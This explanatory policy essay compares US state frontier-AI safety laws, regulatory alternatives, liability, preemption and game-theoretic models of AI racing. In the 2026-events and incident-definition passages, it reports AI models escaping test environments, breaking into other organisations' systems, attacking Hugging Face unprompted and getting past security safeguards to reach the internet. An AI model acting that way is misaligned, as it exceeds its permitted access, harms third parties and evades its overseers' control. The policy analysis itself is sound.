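Three states have passed laws of this kind. California enacted *California SB 53* (2025) in September 2025, and its requirements took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The details of SB 315 below come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

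Under all three laws, a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

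The company must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The laws let each company set its own thresholds for how much danger is too much, but they require it to follow the framework it publishes.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable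 at the time.

If a "critical safety incident" occurs, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, the company has to report it to the state. California gives the company 15 days after it discovers the incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours after it has good reason to believe the incident happened.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
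| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
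| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the lowest revenue at which a company counts as large, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion for the larger company. New York originally planned fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them by 90% to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

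Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. But it would not face these fines, because all three laws apply them only to large developers.

New York also dropped whistleblower protections and mandatory audits from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California has a special whistleblower protection, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

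Illinois is the first state to require audits. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws that relied on developers' own reports. The auditor must be technically competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

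But the auditor mostly checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. A company that promised little can pass easily. Even a company that follows every step of a careful process could release a dangerous model. Similarly, a financial audit can confirm that a company reported its losses properly but can't prevent them.

### Regulating companies instead of models or uses

The state laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers to cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for entity-based regulation, in which coverage depends mainly on what kind of company a developer is. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

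The argument draws partly on California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when it can use more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, so a rule based on training computation alone would have missed it.

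The computing power used to train a model is also hard to measure. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). It doesn't specify whether to count the computing power another model uses to write practice problems, or the computing power lost when a training run fails and the company restarts from an earlier point. If states settled these questions differently, the same model could fall under the law in one state but not in another.

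If a law instead applied to models that show a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people, developers would have a reason not to look for that property, since finding it would subject them to the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful now, when the public relies on the companies for much of what it knows about the risks.

Rules on how people use AI, such as Texas's HB 1709, would burden many ordinary companies and still do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, because its users could neither detect nor fix the deception. The bill, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on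 social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A laboratory might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulating one product at a time makes more sense for drugs.

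A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and regulators would probably notice such a split because so few companies are at the frontier. The more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. If a $20 million project could one day produce a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

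The three state laws combine both approaches, with one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. Revenue is an odd choice for a young industry, because a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but had nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties. Anthropic's framework for legislators avoids this gap by setting a threshold that either high AI revenue or high research spending can meet.

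Entity-based regulation determines only who has to follow the rules. Those rules could range from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections required for nuclear power, so someone who wants strong state direction could support it too.

### Private inspectors with public licences

Governments find it hard to hire people who understand frontier models, and companies have a conflict of interest when they check their own. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman propose a market in regulation to deal with both problems. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman runs Fathom, which published the article.

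Under their plan, the government first decides what result it wants, for example that a model must not give a novice meaningful help in making a dangerous virus. Private organisations then apply for licences to test for that result, each with its own methods. Developers submit their models to these verifiers, and the government can take away a verifier's licence if it misleads officials, loses its independence or lets its tests go out of date. Elected governments would choose the values, and specialists would work out how to test for them.

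This would go further than the audits in Illinois, because companies would have to meet a standard set by the government rather than just follow their own frameworks. Hadfield and Freedman compare the arrangement with American stockbroking, where FINRA, a private body, regulates thousands of firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed something similar. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices, and the original version offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Hadfield and Freedman describe a bill in Ohio that would require courts to presume that a developer verified by a licensed organisation had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win, but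 would need evidence to overcome the presumption.

Competition among verifiers could improve their tests, but it could also weaken them if developers chose the most lenient verifiers. The government's main protection against this is the threat to withdraw a verifier's licence, which works well when mistakes soon become visible. If restaurants approved by one inspector keep making people ill, officials can tell that something is wrong. But if a verifier underestimates the chance of a rare catastrophe, its record may look perfect for years. To catch the mistake, the government would have to repeat some of the tests itself, so it would still need its own experts.

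### Liability for harm that a company can't pay for

People who distrust regulators often prefer lawsuits, which let companies choose their own precautions as long as they pay for the harm they cause. Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

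Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. An insurer would have a reason to inspect a laboratory before covering it and to charge less for good safeguards, so it would do some of a regulator's work. But Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what, and only government can do that. The amount insurers can pay is also limited. If the company bought $10 billion of cover, victims of a $1 trillion disaster could collect at most $60 billion, or 6% of their losses.

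In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way to deal with the rest. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would not. He would also require developers to carry insurance and to pay for harm from especially dangerous systems even if they had been careful.

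Suppose again that a company has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, so other people bear $950 million of the $1 billion in expected annual damage. Suppose also that the same weakness in its models causes ten small accidents a year, each doing $1 million in damage. If courts added $95 million in punitive damages to each case, the company would pay an extra $950 million a year and so bear the full expected cost of the risk while it could still pay. A $200 million monitoring system that halved the risk would then be a good investment, provided that courts reduced the punitive damages to match the lower risk.

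In that example, punitive damages are 95 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, so American courts might well strike these down. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right amount would be $9.5 million per accident, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten.

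The biggest limitation of Weil's method is that it needs small accidents to come first. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus might have caused no similar harm before, so no court would have had a chance to make the company pay damages. And if the terrorist used a model that anyone could download and modify, it might be impossible to prove whose model it was. Liability is most useful for common failures that people can trace, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers.

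Weil's liability proposal also conflicts with the plans for private verification. He wants to raise what a developer expects to pay for a risky model, while the Ohio bill would make it harder to win a case against a verified developer. That trade could be worthwhile if the verifiers are good, but lenient ones would give developers legal protection without making their models much safer.

### Whether federal law should override the states

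Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, also put forward a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Beier and MacCarthy praise it for requiring independent audits of frontier developers. The draft would also preempt (override) state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

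The usual argument for preemption is that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says SB 315 adds to an emerging patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says together they have created a national standard in practice.

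For frontier developers, the second description seems more accurate. The three laws have the same thresholds and nearly the same requirements for safety frameworks. A company that reported every incident within 72 hours and paid for the Illinois audit would meet most of the requirements in all three. The complaint is stronger against laws on how people use AI. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed bills structured like Texas's HB 1709, which would affect banks, hospitals and employers as well as AI companies.

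The states have also allowed for a federal standard. California and New York can let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois would let a company comply with its whole act that way, but only if the federal rule also required equivalent audits. So Congress could set a single standard for incident reports without overriding state law, as long as that standard was at least as strict as the states' own.

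Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will replace strong state laws with something weaker. If a three-year override began in January 2027 and covered SB 315, it would prevent the first two annual audits in Illinois, due in 2028 and 2029. Federal audits could replace them, but only if negotiators kept them in the law and they started on time. It therefore matters whether a federal law lets states set stricter requirements, as Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would.

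Beier and MacCarthy would instead divide the subject between federal and state law. Federal law alone would cover catastrophic risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, while states would keep consumer protection, local data privacy and tort law. This would eliminate much of SB 53 and its successors, because biological weapons and cyberattacks are central to all three state laws.

They also criticise the Obernolte-Trahan draft for treating companies that develop AI differently from companies that deploy it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both. They would apply the law to whoever provides a model to the public. But that would not cover a laboratory that used its most powerful model only for its own research, whereas the state laws require large developers to manage the risks of internal use.

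### Whether disclosure changes anything

People who want more state control object that a company could obey all of these disclosure rules and still release a dangerous model. None of the three state laws lets an official block a model for being unsafe. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer can't operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

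A company's own framework can bind it more tightly. If it has promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing one would break the law. But it can change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. And because a company can be punished for breaking its promises, a cautious lawyer might advise it to make vague ones. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, a phrase that California's law doesn't include.

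Supporters reply that disclosure helps other people act. Customers can choose a safer supplier, insurers can charge riskier companies more, and injured people can use a company's own risk assessments against it in court. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the most important task for now is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, because experts still disagree about how large they are and how to measure them. On this view, Congress could wait until it knows more before deciding whether to create a power to stop models. Waiting is reasonable if the first serious accident is small, but a bad idea if it's a pandemic.

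There is little public evidence yet of how well the laws work. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and California's first summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. According to Beier and MacCarthy, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. Their support suggests that they expect audits to be tolerable, but it doesn't show that audits will change how they behave.

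The first Californian summary may also be hard to interpret, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (including theft or tampering), counts if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If nobody gets hurt, a model's behaviour counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

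Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems four times after escaping from test environments. The company may not have had to report any of those cases to California unless the models also deceived it in the way the law describes. A summary with no incidents could therefore mean that nothing went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that the models did something alarming that the law doesn't cover. Legislators could fix the last problem by requiring companies to report whenever a model gets into someone else's computers without permission, without giving any official the power to stop a release.

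## Whether competition between companies produces too little safety

Targeted rules leave most safety decisions to companies, so they work best when companies already want to be careful. People who favour state direction think competition makes that unlikely. A laboratory that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, so each laboratory skips precautions it would take if its rivals took them too. People who favour markets reply that carelessness also hurts companies, because businesses avoid AI agents that might delete their files, good engineers can work elsewhere, and courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes.

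Companies already lose business when customers notice failures, so the dispute is mainly about precautions that take time now and matter only in a rare disaster.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the race argument as a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

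The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In that example, the chance of disaster is 80%. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is also 0.01 less likely to work in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Overall, the team gains about 0.003 by cutting safety.

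The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5. At that point, a team would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005 from a further cut of 0.01, so neither has a reason to change its safety level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With n teams, each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

Both teams would do better if they both stuck to complete safety. Each would then win half the time with an AI that was sure to work, for an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the equilibrium. Both would sign an agreement to be safe if they could trust each other to keep it.

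Armstrong and his co-authors also looked at what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and e at 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If everyone knows everything, the stronger team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. If its capability is 0.7 and its rival's is 0.6, it chooses safety of 0.1, because with any more the rival could take even fewer precautions and win. The average lead is one-third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%. The paper's formulas give these results when µ is 1:

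| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less hostility between teams makes every version of the model safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can help when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. Teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks.

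Safety also depends on how much skill matters relative to haste. If µ is 2 instead of 1, cutting corners makes less difference to who wins, and two hostile teams that know nothing choose complete safety. Sharing the prize could also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to share extremely large profits. If the losers get some of the money, a rival's victory hurts them less, which lowers e.

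These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for OpenAI and Anthropic. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes a single race with one winner. Real companies release several models a year, share the market and can lose business when people catch them being careless.

*To regulate or not* (2019) adds the possibility that an unsafe team is found out. Teams compete over many rounds and split each round's revenue in proportion to their speed, but a team found to be unsafe earns nothing in that round. Suppose an unsafe team works twice as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, it would get two-thirds of the revenue instead of half. But if it has a 25% chance of being found out, its expected share falls back to half (⅔ × ¾), so it gains nothing by cutting corners.

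That calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and any extra prize for finishing first. If the prize were large enough, a 25% chance of losing one round's revenue would matter little. Detection is also hard, because customers who can tell when a model gives bad answers still can't see whether its developer skipped a test for biological weapons.

### What changes when companies can watch each other

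Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a different result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting companies respond to each other. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is beyond what safety research can handle, and it permanently ends both companies' profits.

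Racing makes a company's profits grow faster, but slowing down, or "pacing", makes it more likely to survive to collect them, so even a selfish company has a reason to pace. Two evenly matched companies can't sustain pacing if the rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the rate of disaster is above (1 − g)α, constant racing isn't stable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

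One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, and the disaster rate stays the same however far AI gets ahead, these limits correspond to a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster each year. The companies race if the chance is below 39% and pace if it is above 63%. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

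The result is less comforting than it first sounds, because the companies count a disaster only as lost profit. In this illustrative example, they would race at a 30% annual risk of catastrophe, which hardly anyone outside the industry would accept. If faster safety research brought g to 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, or annual risks of about 10% and 18%, because a company that paced itself would give up less growth. A government could make restraint easier by paying for safety research, without directing anyone.

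*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game with the same pattern, in which unsafe players risk losing everything. If both players are always safe, each expects 59 points. If one switches to being unsafe, it expects 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. At a 40% risk of disaster that is 73 points, so switching scores better. At 60% it is 49, so staying safe does. But even at 60%, a player whose rival is unsafe does better by being unsafe too, because staying safe would earn only 5.4 points. At that level of risk, a player therefore has reason to be safe only if it expects its rival to be safe.

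Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the older model about the effect of information. They found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. With the same illustrative figures, pacing is sustainable only if companies' progress stays hidden for less than about seven months at a disaster rate of 0.9 (59% a year), or about one month at a rate of 0.6 (45% a year).

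The difference arises because a company in a single race can use the information only to decide how much risk to take, while in a long competition it can also use it to punish a rival that breaks an informal agreement. Frontier AI currently looks more like a long competition, since companies release models often and can change speed. It would become more like a single race if companies believed they could never catch up with the first to automate AI research. They would then have the strongest reason to hide their progress at the time when openness mattered most.

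### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Such a pledge is hard for one company to keep, because its rivals can continue development while it pauses. The removal fits the view that competition weakens safety, especially since Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI safety.

Accidents also became public. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July and a fourth in September. An internal OpenAI model also got past security safeguards in September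 and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

These accidents show that the companies' precautions failed, but not that competition was the reason. A government laboratory with no rivals could also set up a test badly. What Anthropic found once it gave safety more attention is slightly better evidence. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security and related work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Outsiders can't tell how serious those problems were, but the company clearly had a lot of work left to do.

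Yet the companies also slowed down without a law requiring it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after the model reached the internet, and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

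Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had already held back Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

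In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks competition can reward companies for adopting safety practices. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, though he accepts that commercial competition also causes a very real race to the bottom.

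The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but doubts the strategy. Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead requires building more powerful models, which encourages rivals to do the same. If Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, the industry ends up copying them and reaching dangerous capabilities sooner. The story also comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and job candidates have a reason to praise what the company is proud of.

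Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the same announcement called for laws that might hold back Anthropic's competitors. But if investors had expected the six-week delay to ruin the company's position, the price would probably have fallen.

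A company does much less alone than it wants everyone to do. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines AI might need only six more generations to reach extreme capabilities. Over six generations, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

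Anthropic describes its waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, so the company might lengthen it. But it could also drop it, because its voluntary measures aren't permanent commitments. The main weakness of relying on self-restraint is that companies willing to give up some weeks of progress can change their minds whenever a rival gets too close.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Company leaders say they would do more on safety if their rivals had to do it too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, within a nine-hour period. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

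Amodei's September essay divides the problem by who has to act. Anthropic could invite outside evaluators in without waiting for others, and it promised to do so. Limiting the speed of progress would require the whole industry to act, and some kinds of coordination would require government help. Companies that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, which is meant to prevent cartels. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei says governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

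This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but each does better by leaving it to others, like the two teams that cut their safety to 0.5 although both would prefer 1. The companies' behaviour fits that account. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported pacing in September, but Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google didn't break a promise, because Amodei's idea of pacing doesn't require companies to stop releasing models, but its rivals had given up time while Google kept releasing them.

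Sceptics think the leading companies have another motive. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let the existing leaders write the rules and keep newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and others that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. In August the columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag. Drivers must then slow down and may not overtake, so the leader has little reason to object.

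Whether leaders would benefit depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another. If both have to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, the first stays about three months ahead. If a law instead barred every laboratory from going beyond a certain level of capability until safety improved, the leader would reach that level and stop, and its rival would catch up three months later. Amodei has proposed both kinds of limit, and under the second Anthropic would lose any lead it had.

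A law that covers only frontier companies also exempts small firms until they approach the frontier. A start-up making video tools wouldn't have to comply, but one trying to overtake OpenAI would have to follow the full rules as soon as it got close, which might discourage investors from backing it. The leaders' proposals can therefore be both sincere and profitable. A legislator can judge them without knowing the leaders' motives, by asking whether a rule would make the leading companies do something costly that they aren't already doing.

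The leaders still want companies to compete. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI wants common safety standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants binding rules because he thinks one company's failure to comply could endanger the public.

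### Whether a state project would end the race or move it abroad

Advocates of a single national project think it would solve the problem more completely than rules would, because laboratories inside one organisation would have no reason to race each other. The government would first have to stop private companies from developing frontier AI separately. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that it might do this by using the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

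Even then, China would have its laboratories. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster depends on hostility multiplied by the number of teams. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company compete, with µ at 1 and hostility, e, at 0.5. The chance of disaster is 33%. If the American companies merge and e stays the same, it falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and e rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 50%. Going from three teams to two makes the race safer only if hostility rises by less than half.

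In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a national project would greatly increase hostility between the United States and China. The usual reason for such a project is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if China's leaders believe that too, they have a strong reason to sabotage the American project or attack before it succeeds. The race would also leave less time to make sure that anyone could control the result. The assumptions used to justify racing therefore imply that it is extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman think each country would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other, so the problem is more a lack of trust than incompatible goals.

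*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares a single Western project with several. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might also push China to go faster, so its overall effect on racing is uncertain. Forethought leans against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would also end Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies push each other to adopt better safety practices.

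The best reply is that only governments can negotiate treaties. OpenAI has no authority to sign one with China or to inspect a Chinese data center. A government that ran its own project could offer to stop it if China promised to do the same. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a single project is a good idea, describes how such a project might keep that option open. A board of technical experts with legal authority would have to approve each new training run, staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and a separate team would develop ways to check that other countries were keeping an agreement.

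But a government would have to choose those features, and the usual purpose of such a project gives it a reason not to. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the ultimate goal to be reaching AGI before America's adversaries do. The project's leaders would have to be willing to stop while they thought they were winning.

A government also does not need to own the laboratories to negotiate with other countries. The White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, even though all the leading American laboratories are private. If the two countries agreed on a limit, Congress could impose it on private companies by law. Negotiation is therefore a good reason for the government to have the power to slow or stop development, but a much weaker reason for it to develop AI itself.

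A state project could even make an agreement harder to keep. Outsiders learn roughly what a private laboratory can do when it releases a model, but a secret government project might release nothing for years. Fudenberg and Koh found that such long delays can destroy mutual restraint, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. To reassure China, the United States would have to let it verify what the project was doing, perhaps through inspections or controls built into the chips. But Aschenbrenner wanted the project at a secure site so that China couldn't find out.

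## Whether officials can foresee where the technology is going

A government that directs frontier AI has to predict how the technology will develop, whether it is choosing research to fund or deciding which models need a licence. Sceptics of state direction think officials badly overrate their ability to do this, and some people who want the state to prepare for advanced AI agree. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that governments have historically been terrible at predicting technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of the Act obsolete almost at once.

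The sceptics draw on two older arguments, one about who has the relevant knowledge and one about when they get it.

### Scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy depends on who has the relevant knowledge. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Millions of people each hold a few such facts, which change daily and are lost when officials combine them into statistics.

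Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and the people who use it start to economise, although hardly any of them know about the mine. A ministry trying to get the same result would have to find out who uses tin, what for, and what each of them could use instead.

Later writers often add that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Hayek doesn't use the term. For example, an experienced researcher may sense that a training run is going wrong before she can say why, and officials couldn't collect that knowledge with a form.

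This is a strong argument against letting officials choose products and methods. In 2021 no ministry could have worked out whether programmers, lawyers or students would pay most for a language model. But a handful of companies make the main decisions about frontier AI, and each plans centrally. Hayek called the delegation of planning to organised industries, which he equated with monopoly, a halfway house between central planning and competition. Five competing laboratories aren't a monopoly, but they are far fewer than the buyers and sellers in the tin market. His argument therefore applies better to the thousands of businesses that find uses for the models than to the few that train them.

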